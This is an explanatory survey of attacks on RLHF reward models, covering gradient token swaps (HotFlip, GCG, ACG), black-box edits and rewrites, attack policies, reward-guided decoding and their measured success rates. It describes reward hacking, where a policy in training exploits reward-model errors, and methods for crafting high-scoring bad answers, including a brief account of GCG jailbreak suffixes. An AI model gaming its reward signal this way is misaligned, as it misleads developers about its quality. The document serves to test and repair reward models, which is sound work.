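# Who attacks the reward model: kinds of attacker, their relative strength, and their likeness to the policy in training

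## Reward models and the four kinds of attacker

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a second model to those choices. This second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. In the last step, the first model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

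The method depends on accurate scores. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy in training can soon write answers unlike any of them. If the reward model overrates some of these answers, training makes the policy write them often, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can attack the reward model beforehand by deliberately searching for bad answers that it scores highly. They can use four kinds of attacker: programs that swap tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) using the reward model's gradients; programs that edit or reword an answer using only its score; language models trained with reinforcement learning to attack; and people. Researchers have so far only partly answered how much each kind finds, whether a small attacker can break a large reward model, and which attacker comes closest to what the policy will later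 do.

### Training a reward model, and training against it

A reward model is usually a language model with one part exchanged. In place of the layer that predicts the next token it has a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, written here as *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, the chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and the rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

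$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where *D* is the set of comparisons.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bathroom?" The good answer is "No. The mixture gives off toxic gas." The bad answer is "Yes, the two together clean better." If the reward model scores the good answer 2.0 and the bad answer −1.0, the difference is 3, the predicted probability that a person prefers the good answer is about 0.95, and the loss on this pair is about 0.05. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 3.05, and training would strongly push the good answer's score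 up and the bad answer's score down.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and calling an answer's score "too high" requires a comparison with another answer's score. The loss also covers only the answers in *D*. The reward model will score strings that no annotator saw, but nothing in the training directly determines those scores.

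The policy then trains on those numbers. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the training policy, π<sub>init</sub> is the initial policy (the same model before reinforcement learning starts), *P* is the distribution of prompts, and β sets the strength of the second term, a penalty on KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the training policy's output distribution has moved from the initial policy's. It is the average of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π<sub>init</sub>(*y*|*x*) over answers that the training policy writes, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If the training policy writes an answer twenty times as often as the initial policy did, this difference is the natural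 logarithm of 20, or about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by about 0.3. The penalty can be far larger for answers that the initial policy would almost never have written, so some attack strings are of little benefit to a policy in training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used this kind of KL penalty as of 2026.

The penalty slows the drift but doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which the reward model's score rises while true reward strictly falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard way of measuring it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters)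 on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold model's score, which served as the measure of true quality, first rose and later fell.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe the policy in training as an adversary that exploits whatever weaknesses the reward model has. A deliberate attack before training tries to find those weaknesses while developers can still repair them, but whether it finds the same ones depends on the attacker.

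### What counts as a successful attack

A high score alone proves nothing, because good answers score highly too. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, put the criterion in two parts. Write *y*′ for the attacked answer, *y* for a comparison answer to the same prompt, and *g* for the gold judgement, meaning whatever measure of real quality the study trusts. The attack succeeds when

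$$r(x,y') > r(x,y) \quad\text{while}\quad g(x,y') < g(x,y)$$

In the bleach example, a reworded "yes" that scores 2.3 against the warning's 2.0 is a successful attack, since people would still prefer the warning. An edit that changed "Yes" to "No" might also raise the score, but it would not count because the higher score would be correct. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also includes the opposite error, a good answer that scores below a bad one. That error matters to anyone repairing a reward model, though it does not draw a policy towards bad text.

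The gold judgement can come from people, a stronger reward model or a large language model. People are the most direct source and the most expensive. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators judge 50 samples per method without knowing which attack had produced which answer. A stronger reward model is cheaper, and they used one with 70 billion parameters to check attacks on targets with 8 billion. They also used large language models as judges, showing each pair in both orders and accepting a verdict only if it was the same both times. They caution that the attack may also fool such a judge, in which case the study undercounts successful attacks.

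Other studies have no separate judging step. Tamber and colleagues edit an answer that a benchmark already marks as rejected and keep that label. This is reasonable when the edits are misspellings and swapped words, which seldom improve an answer. It would be much riskier if a language model did the rewording, since it might correct the answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, use only scores and rely on the attacking text being plainly nonsense to any reader.

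Even a two-part criterion can be met by chance, because the reward model and the gold judgement may disagree at random about two answers that are nearly alike. For their tests with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule. The attacked answer must score above the average of the initial policy's answers to that prompt, while its gold score must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the gold average. They describe this cutoff as the bottom 5 per cent of the initial policy's answers, but if the scores follow a normal distribution it is closer to the bottom 2.5 per cent.

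The comparison answer also differs from study to study. Tamber and colleagues require the edited answer to beat the benchmark's preferred answer, Bukharin and colleagues' strict rule requires it to beat the initial policy's average, and Zhang and colleagues require it to beat an answer by GPT-5. If these three scores were 2.0, 0.8 and 3.1 for the bleach prompt, an attacked answer scoring 1.5 would succeed only under Bukharin and colleagues' strict rule. Because the papers use different thresholds, their attack success rates can't be ranked against each other.

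### The difference from jailbreaking

The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to produce something it should refuse. An attack on a reward model instead keeps the prompt fixed and changes the answer that the reward model scores.

The formal statements show how far apart the two tasks are. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against chat models, the attacker writes a prompt *x*, the victim model replies with an answer *y*, and a separate classifier rates the exchange for toxicity, *T*(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward is an average over the answers that the victim might give:

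$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{victim}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[T(x,y)\big]$$

The attacker here has to work through a second model's behaviour, which varies from one sample to the next. An attacker of a reward model submits *y* and receives *r*(*x*, *y*), with no victim model writing text in between.

Failure is also easier to define for a reward model than for a chat model. Tamber and colleagues argue that the range of undesirable things a chat model could write has no real limit, which makes it hard to say exactly when a jailbreak has worked, whereas a rejected answer either outscores the preferred one or does not. But the score comparison is only half of the criterion. The answer must also still be bad, and checking that requires the gold judgement, which raises the same difficulty as judging a jailbreak.

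The two fields share methods such as gradient-guided token swaps, which are used both to find jailbreak prompts and to inflate scores. But a method that does well at one task may do badly at the other, so jailbreaking results are weak evidence about reward models without a separate test.

### Four attackers on one prompt

Attackers differ first in their access to the reward model. With white-box access, an attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the input. With score access (also called black-box access), an attacker can submit any text but sees only its score. A developer testing its own reward model has both kinds of access. An outsider testing a model behind a paid interface may have only score access, and the policy in training also learns only from scores.

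Take the bleach prompt again, with the bad answer standing at −1.0. All the moves and scores here are invented.

A gradient attacker edits the bad answer by swapping tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement for each token would raise the score most, runs the most promising swaps through the reward model, and keeps the best one. The first swap might change "better" to "thoroughly" and raise the score to −0.6. The method doesn't require the text to read well, so the answer may read badly after a few dozen swaps.

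A black-box editor starts from the same sentence but doesn't use gradients. It tries small changes, such as doubling a word, dropping a letter or swapping two neighbouring words, then scores every version and keeps the highest-scoring one. A rewriter is also a black-box attacker, but it makes larger changes because it uses a language model to reword the sentence. Asked for an authoritative tone, it might return "Yes. Professional cleaners routinely combine the two for a deeper result", which scores 0.4.

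An attack policy writes several answers of its own to the prompt, without needing the bad answer. It receives a score for each and shifts its weights towards those that scored better than the rest. The first update changes very little, but what the policy learns on one prompt carries over to the next, and after thousands of prompts it may have settled on a pattern that raises scores on almost any prompt.

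A person looks at some scored answers and guesses, for example, that longer and more reassuring answers score higher, then writes three friendly paragraphs recommending the mixture. Zhang and colleagues sort earlier work by method and put most of the well-known biases under manual construction: the preferences for length and flattery, and several tricks with wording and templates.

| Attacker | Access needed | Texts it can produce | Learns across prompts? | What its objective asks for |
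|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token swaps | White-box | A starting answer with some tokens replaced, readable or not | No, each search starts afresh | A high score only |
| Black-box editors and rewriters | Score access | Editors: misspelt, shuffled or altered versions of a starting answer. Rewriters: fluent rewordings of it | Usually no | A high score only |
| Attack policies | Score access, in some designs to a second reward model as well | Whatever the model can generate, from fluent prose to gibberish | Yes, through its weights | Depends on the design: a high score only, or a high score and a bad answer |
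| People | Score access, or just knowledge of common biases | Anything a person can write, mostly readable | Yes, by noticing patterns | A high score and a bad answer |

The last column needs some explanation. An attacker that seeks only a high score can get one by writing a good answer, so each design has to prevent that. Editors and token swappers start with a bad answer and make changes that seldom fix it. Bukharin and colleagues give the attack policy a reward that rises with the target's score and falls with the score a second reward model gives the same text. If both reward models overrate an answer, the attack policy isn't rewarded for producing it, so it can miss errors that the two models share. Zhang and colleagues reward only a high score, but pass the attack policy's tokens through a fixed mapping that scrambles their meaning, so that fluent writing reaches the reward model as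 nonsense.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method shares features with more than one kind of attacker. They train a policy on preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they choose a token that is among the policy's most likely and raises the reward model's score. The method writes whole new answers, as an attack policy does, but no weights change during the attack, so it learns nothing from one prompt to the next.

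## Gradient attacks that swap tokens

Gradient-guided token swapping, which needs white-box access, began as an attack on text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) made a news classifier misclassify articles by changing a few characters. Other researchers later used the same core calculation to attack chat models and then reward models.

### How the search works

The attacker writes the token at position *i* as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the model's fixed vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model processes. Swapping token *a* for token *b* moves the 1 to *b*'s entry, which changes the embedding from *e*<sub>a</sub> to *e*<sub>b</sub>.

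The attacker runs the reward model forwards once to get the score and backwards once to get the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub>, which gives the slope of the score with respect to the embedding at position *i*. The estimated gain from the swap is the change in embedding times that slope:

$$\Delta r \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial\, r(x,y)}{\partial e_i}$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same quantity as the gradient's entry for *b* minus its entry for *a*, where the gradient is taken with respect to the one-hot vector.

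The estimate saves a lot of computing. An answer of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000, allows about 12.8 million single swaps, and scoring them all exactly would take one run of the reward model per swap. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every swap. The attacker shortlists the swaps with the highest estimates, runs the reward model on each resulting answer and keeps the answer with the highest score. The attacker then computes a new gradient for that answer and repeats the process until the score is high enough or the attack reaches its limit on computing.

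The attack needs exact scoring because the gradient describes only how the score changes near the current embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away. Take the last word of "Yes, the two together clean better", which scores −1.0. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that "better" is at (1, 1), where the gradient is (0.6, 0.2), and that the true score also drops by 0.2 times the square of the move along the first coordinate. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this drop.

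| Replacement for "better" | Embedding | Estimated gain | Estimated score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sparkling" | (5, 1) | +2.4 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| "thoroughly" | (2, 1) | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "faster" | (1, 2) | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

An attacker who trusted the estimates would choose "sparkling" and lower the score by 0.8. By scoring three candidates exactly, the attacker finds the mistake and chooses "thoroughly" instead, which raises the score by 0.4. But exact scoring can't help if a token with an excellent true score has an estimate too poor to make the shortlist.

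### What HotFlip, GCG and ACG each add

The gradient estimate comes from HotFlip, which combined it with a beam search that kept ten partly edited texts at each step instead of only the best one. Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each change and ranked edits by estimated gain instead of scoring every candidate exactly. In one attack on a classifier that read individual characters, changing one letter in the word "mood" switched the label of an article about Soweto from "World" at 57 per cent confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95 per cent.

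Swapping whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier using only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they could build only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2 per cent of the sentences the classifier had got right. Attackers of reward models rarely impose such limits, because a bad answer remains bad even if the swaps turn it into nonsense.

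Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, adds an exact scoring step, which uses a forward pass of the model to choose between the swaps that the gradient proposes. Tamber and colleagues call their gradient attack HotFlip, but it also scores every candidate exactly. Each step scores 16 variants of each of 16 partly edited answers, or 256 candidates, for up to 512 steps. The attack succeeded on 95 per cent of rejected answers against their 3-billion-parameter reward model, about as often as simple black-box edits did. The full test of 300 answers took roughly 24 hours on one H100 data-centre graphics processor, or about five minutes per answer.

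GCG swaps tokens without adding or removing any, so the answer keeps its starting length. A preference for long answers is one of the best-known faults of reward models, and a fixed-length search can't reveal it unless the attacker tries starting texts of several lengths. HotFlip can insert and delete characters by treating each edit as a chain of swaps that shifts the rest of the word along, but these edits take longer to generate.

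Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), published by Haize Labs in 2024, is a faster version of GCG. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) chose it over GCG for its speed. The paper's settings include three candidate tokens per position and an annealing value that falls from 9 to 2 during the run. The falling value fits a search that changes many tokens at once early on and only a few near the end. That would make sense for a long string, because almost any position can be improved at the start, but later on, swaps that help individually may work less well together.

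### Why a score is an easier objective than a set text

GCG began as a way of finding prompt suffixes that jailbreak chat models. The attacker fixes a target reply *t*, typically the opening of a compliant answer, and searches for a prompt *x* that makes the chat model likely to write it. The loss is a sum over the target's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{k} \log p\,(t_k \mid x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

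Every term has to be small, because a model that gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.9 will write the whole target only about 35 per cent of the time. The model may also write the compliant opening and then refuse, because the target is only a stand-in for the harmful answer the attacker wants.

An attacker of a reward model tries to raise the score directly, without such an intermediate goal. Any string may raise it, and a small increase counts as progress. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) adapted GCG to this purpose by replacing the loss above with a squared error on the reward model's score.

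Like an attack on a reward model, an attack on a chat model can be expressed as maximising a score, in this case the log-likelihood of the target reply, as Tamber and colleagues point out. The two attacks differ in how closely the score matches the attacker's aim, although a high score alone is not enough for a successful attack.

### How decoding can undo a swap

The search edits a list of token IDs. To send the result to another system, the attacker usually has to decode it into text, which that system's tokeniser then splits into tokens again. If the search ends with the token "clean" followed by the token "er", the decoded text is "cleaner", and a tokeniser that has a single token for "cleaner" will use it instead. The reward model then receives different embeddings from the ones the attacker optimised, and the score may fall.

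Tokens that look alike can score differently. In one of the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, two tokens that both read "HOPE" scored 4.156 and 4.125. The difference is tiny for a single word, but a long attack string may depend on dozens of such choices. Some of the lowest-scoring strings in the same study contain a control marker for the start of a text, which a service that accepts only plain text would normally reject.

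The usual precaution is to decode and re-tokenise every candidate before the exact scoring and discard any whose tokens change. A developer needs this check if training passes answers to the reward model as text, because the policy can then benefit only from token sequences that survive re-tokenising. If the policy and the reward model share a tokeniser, training can instead pass the policy's tokens directly, and even an unusual split would keep its score.

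### A complete search at length one

A gradient search may stop at a string that no single token swap improves, even though a much better string exists, and its result doesn't show how far it fell short. For one-token answers, scoring every token in the vocabulary is certain to find the best one. Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored about 256,000 replies for each model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for each built on Meta's Llama 3.

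The top answers were mostly sensible. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and "felicity" second. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The smaller model's average score over the tokens shared by all ten vocabularies was −5.28, about seven standard deviations below its score for "LOVE". "LOVE" is not an exploit, but a search that sampled tokens at random would rarely find a score close to that high.

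Christian and colleagues compared prompts and found that a few tokens scored highly both as the best thing ever and as the worst thing ever, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. Other words were wrongly ranked near the bottom. In the 3-billion-parameter model, "homosexuals" came almost last, among fragments of computer code. They suspect that such words occur mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

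They also searched exhaustively over more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that internet users had ranked in 1.8 million paired comparisons, which let them compare the models' rankings with people's. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one model with 8 billion parameters ranked "Sports bra" first. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between one model and another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The users were a self-selected group who also saw pictures, so some disagreement with the models was to be expected. The disagreement among the models is harder to justify, and it suggests that a string optimised against one reward model may lose much of its advantage on another.

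### Longer strings

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues switched to GCG. They had to modify it because the original algorithm tends to loop in searches over two to five tokens. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the best short string scored 9.45, almost five points above the best single token.

Much of the increase came from the Markdown sign for bold type, a pair of asterisks on either side of a word. The word "LOVE" scored 4.56 without the asterisks and 9.05 with them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap amounts to a prediction that about 99 per cent of people would prefer the version with asterisks. This is a much clearer fault than anything at the top of the one-token ranking, and exposing it took only two additional pieces of punctuation.

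Further length added little to the score. On a similar prompt without the words "in one word", a search starting from a row of x's reached 9.68, and one starting from a reasonable sentence about subjectivity reached 9.34. The scores differ, so at least one search missed the maximum. The higher-scoring text is ungrammatical but warm in tone, with "authentic Love" in the middle and "Cheers friend!" at the end. Christian and colleagues present these runs as a proof of concept, and nobody judged whether the strings were worse answers than the ones they outscored.

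Kwa and colleagues had attacked a larger reward model with much longer strings a year earlier. They proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. To see how extreme the scores could get, they ran ACG against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens and took about 8 hours on one H100.

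The best string scored 2.24, while 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model of the time, averaged 0.33. Kwa and colleagues regarded the gain of 1.9 points as small, especially as the chat model would almost never have written the string. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.9 points means a predicted chance of about 87 per cent of being preferred. The average is also a lenient baseline, because the search should be judged by its gain over the best of the 16,000 texts, which must have scored above 0.33.

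Starling's smaller rise in score doesn't show that it is sturdier than the small Gemma model, because each reward model has its own scale and the two attacks differed in prompt, length and algorithm. The Starling run does show that 8 hours of white-box search do not automatically produce an enormous score. A string with such a score could still exist, since ACG may have stopped well short of the maximum.

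### Gradients that choose where to edit

The strings described so far are mostly gibberish or close to it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports an attack that keeps the text readable by using the gradient only to choose where to change it. The attack starts from a pair of answers that the reward model ranks correctly. It computes the gradient of the score difference at every token and picks the five positions in each answer where the gradient is largest. GPT-4o then rewords both answers at those positions, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The cycle repeats up to 15 times and stops as soon as the worse answer scores at least as high as the better one.

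The paper tests four reward models. Two come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Beaver-7B was trained for safety, and Poisoned-Reward-7B was trained on data in which 10 per cent of the examples were deliberately corrupted. The answer pairs come from Anthropic HH, where people chose the less harmful of two answers, and from TruthfulQA, where one answer is true and the other invented. The reversal rates include only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the attack.

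| Reward model | Anthropic HH: ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed | TruthfulQA: ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

Before any attack, three of the four models ranked far fewer than half of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Their reversal rates of 60 per cent or more therefore apply only to the minority of pairs they had ranked correctly, perhaps by a narrow margin. On Anthropic HH, the reversal rate falls steadily as the starting accuracy rises. With only four models, this may be a coincidence, but narrow margins would also explain it, because a small change in score can reverse a close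 ranking.

Counting the reversals as errors also assumes that GPT-4o preserved the quality of both answers. In one published example, the better reply to a person who enjoys getting drunk suggests deep breathing in a calm, neutral tone before the attack. After the attack, it opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to". The advice is the same, but some people might reasonably like the new version less, in which case the reward model's lower score would be partly right.

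How much the gradient contributed is unclear. The attack used it to choose where GPT-4o should edit, but not to find words that would move the score in the desired direction, and the paper does not compare these positions with randomly chosen ones. The paper's other attack on unpoisoned models uses no gradients. It appends a stock warning to the better answer and a stock endorsement to the worse one, with at most five attempts per pair. It reversed more pairs than the gradient-guided rewording in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and it reversed 99.4 per cent against Beaver-7B on TruthfulQA. This comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the stock phrases, because an answer that warns readers against itself has arguably become worse.

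## Attacks that edit or rewrite answers using only the score

An attacker without gradients can still change an answer, see how the reward model scores each new version, and keep the best. If *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of answers kept after round *t*, the next round produces

$$S_{t+1} = \operatorname{top}_n\Big(S_t \,\cup \bigcup_{y' \in S_t} \text{propose}(y')\Big)$$

where top<sub>n</sub> keeps the *n* answers with the highest scores. The search stops when one of them scores above the comparison answer, or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

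The attacks differ mainly in how much each proposed change alters the answer. Larger changes can move the score faster, but they make it harder to be sure the answer is still bad.

| Attack | What one proposal changes | How the attack uses scores |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | One character or word | Scores every candidate, often for many rounds |
| Masked-model swaps | One word or token, replaced by one that fits the context | Scores every candidate, often for many rounds |
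| Synonym and style substitution | Some words, or the tone and format of the whole answer | Scores candidates in a search, or ignores scores in a fixed test |
| Prompted rewriters | The whole answer | Anything from no scores at all to new scores every round |
| Decoding steered by the reward model | The next token of a new answer | Scores a few candidate tokens at each position |

### Character and word edits

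The simplest attack that Tamber and colleagues tested inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. It starts from a rejected answer and runs the same beam search as their HotFlip attack, with 256 candidates a round. Each round keeps 16 answers, at most eight of which may come from the previous round. Keeping some old answers protects the search from a round of bad edits, and the limit ensures that it continues to explore new text.

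The attack has no way to predict which edits will help, but with 256 attempts per round it hardly needs one. If only one random edit in 50 raises the score, the chance that at least one of 256 independent edits does so is still above 99 per cent.

The search needs many queries. If it runs for the full 512 rounds, it scores about 131,000 candidates for a single answer. A developer can do that on its own hardware, but an outsider who pays for each query may not be able to afford it.

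Testing a model with a smaller search, which tries fewer candidates, can make it look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with retrievers, models that score passages for a search engine. A search that kept 8 passages, made 8 variants of each and ran for 128 rounds succeeded 72 per cent of the time against an ordinary retriever and 9 per cent of the time against one trained to resist simple edits. The full search tried about 16 times as many candidates, and the rates rose to 99.7 and 78 per cent.

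### Swaps that fit the sentence

A masked language model predicts hidden words from the words around them. An attacker can hide a word in the answer, take the model's most likely replacements as candidates, and choose among them using the reward model's scores. Tamber and colleagues used ModernBERT-large, a small open model of this kind, inside the same beam search.

In "Yes, the two together clean better", the masked model might replace "better" with "thoroughly", "faster" or "everything". All three fit the grammar, whereas a random character edit would usually misspell a word. Answers edited this way are easier to read than those produced by simple edits or gradient-guided swaps, but they still read oddly after a hundred swaps.

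Synonym attacks replace words only with others of similar meaning, and style attacks change the tone or layout of a whole answer. Bukharin and colleagues used TextFooler, a synonym attack, and StyleAdv, a style attack, as baselines for their attack policy.

### Results on a 3-billion-parameter reward model

Tamber and colleagues compared these edits with their gradient attack, HotFlip, on a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives each prompt one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and removed every prompt on which any of the compared models already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one. They drew 100 of the remaining prompts, which gave 300 rejected answers whose scores the attacks tried to raise above those of the chosen answers.

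| Attack | Access | Success rate | Published mean rounds | Mean for successes alone, if failures count as 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Score | 93.3% | 97.9 | 68 |
| HotFlip token swaps | White-box | 95.3% | 93.8 | 73 |
| Masked-model swaps | Score | 99.3% | 48.6 | 45 |

The last column is recalculated because the paper describes its means inconsistently. According to the methods section, a failed attack is recorded as 512 rounds, but according to the results caption, the average covers only successful attacks.

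The figures fit the first description better. Against a version of the reward model trained heavily on simple edits, the simple-edit attack succeeded on only 29.7 per cent of answers and took a mean of 408 rounds. If that mean covered only successes, most of them would have come late in the search. If failures count as 512, the successes took about 161 rounds on average, which is more plausible. On this reading, simple-edit attacks that succeeded against the original model needed slightly fewer rounds than successful HotFlip attacks.

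Access to the weights was therefore not decisive here. HotFlip succeeded on six more answers than simple edits and on 12 fewer than masked-model swaps. All three attacks use the same beam search with exact scoring, so the gradient affects only which candidates HotFlip proposes, and good proposals matter less with 256 exact scores per round.

They would matter more if each query were expensive, or if the reward model were harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs:

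| Size of Skywork-Reward-V2 | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

Masked-model swaps succeeded most often at every model size. HotFlip beat simple edits by the widest margin, 11 points, against the 3-billion-parameter model, which resisted all three attacks best.

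### Rewriters that see scores and rewriters that do not

A prompted language model can replace the edit program in this loop. The attacker shows it the prompt, the answer and the current score, and asks for several rewordings. The reward model scores them, and the attacker returns the scores with a request for more. In the bleach example, if versions mentioning professional cleaners score higher, the rewriter might produce more of them in the next batch. Random edits can't exploit such a pattern, because the program picks each one without using what earlier edits had in common.

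Even without finding a pattern, an attacker can raise an answer's score a lot by picking the highest-scoring of many paraphrases. If the paraphrases' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 will on average score about 2.5 points above the mean. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.5-point lead raises the predicted chance of being preferred from 50 to 92 per cent.

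A rewriter that works once, without seeing scores, has neither advantage. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrase prompts and answers from the original RewardBench in a single pass. Paraphrasing was one of 28 fixed transformations they tested, along with others such as misspellings, extra punctuation and format changes. They measured how often a reward model still ranked the better answer first. The results below are for a reward model they trained in the standard way.

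| Part of RewardBench | Correct before | Correct after all transformations | Drop from paraphrase, in points | Drop from the other transformations, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Paraphrasing did less damage than the other transformations, except on safety prompts. A pair that moves from wrong to right cancels one that moves from right to wrong, so more rankings may have changed than the drops in the table show.

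As a baseline for their own method, Pathmanathan and Huang tested a language model that rewrites one answer using some score information. Its prompt contains both answers and their scores, a quality that may explain the difference, and a list of words to focus on. They took only one sample per test example to save money, so the rewriter never received the score of its own version. The GPT-4o attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* came closer to repeatedly rewriting with score feedback, but it used gradients to choose where to edit.

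Inserting text is another one-shot attack. Tamber and colleagues added unrelated sentences to chosen answers, either directly or with a language model that blended them in, and counted any rise in score as a success. Only 2.33 per cent of insertions raised the score of their 3-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 31.2 per cent for a retriever. But they tried 100 sentences per answer, and an attacker needs only one that works. The average doesn't show how the successes were spread over the answers, but if they were spread evenly, trying all 100 sentences would find about two that work for each answer.

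### Decoding steered by the reward model

An attacker can also let the reward model guide a new answer as a language model writes it. Pathmanathan and Huang call their version REFORM. In the search for bad answers that score highly, their policy trained on reversed preferences, π⁻, lists its five most likely next tokens at position *i*, and REFORM chooses

$$y_i = \arg\max_{v \,\in\, \text{top-5}} \Big[\, r\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-\big(v \mid x, y_{<i}\big) \Big]$$

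Here *y*<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the text so far, and α sets how strongly the search prefers likely tokens. REFORM adds the chosen token to the answer and repeats the step.

For the bleach prompt, π⁻ might generate "Yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" as candidate first words. The reward model then picks the most promising one, but it can pick "No" only if π⁻ includes it among the candidates.

REFORM needs 500 scorings for an answer of 100 tokens, whereas the beam searches above averaged between 12,000 and 25,000 per answer. However, the reward model must score unfinished answers, although it was trained on complete ones. A beginning that scores well may lead to an ending that scores badly, and REFORM never goes back to change an earlier token.

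Pathmanathan and Huang found more bad answers with high scores when they chose from ten or more tokens instead of five, but the text was less readable. They kept the limit at five because they planned to retrain the reward model on the results and didn't want meaningless text in its data.

The REFORM experiments used reward models built from Mistral 7B, with 512 examples each from Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. REFORM clearly beat prompted rewriting at finding good answers that score too low. It did about as well as the baselines at finding bad answers that score too high, which are the ones that lead to reward hacking.

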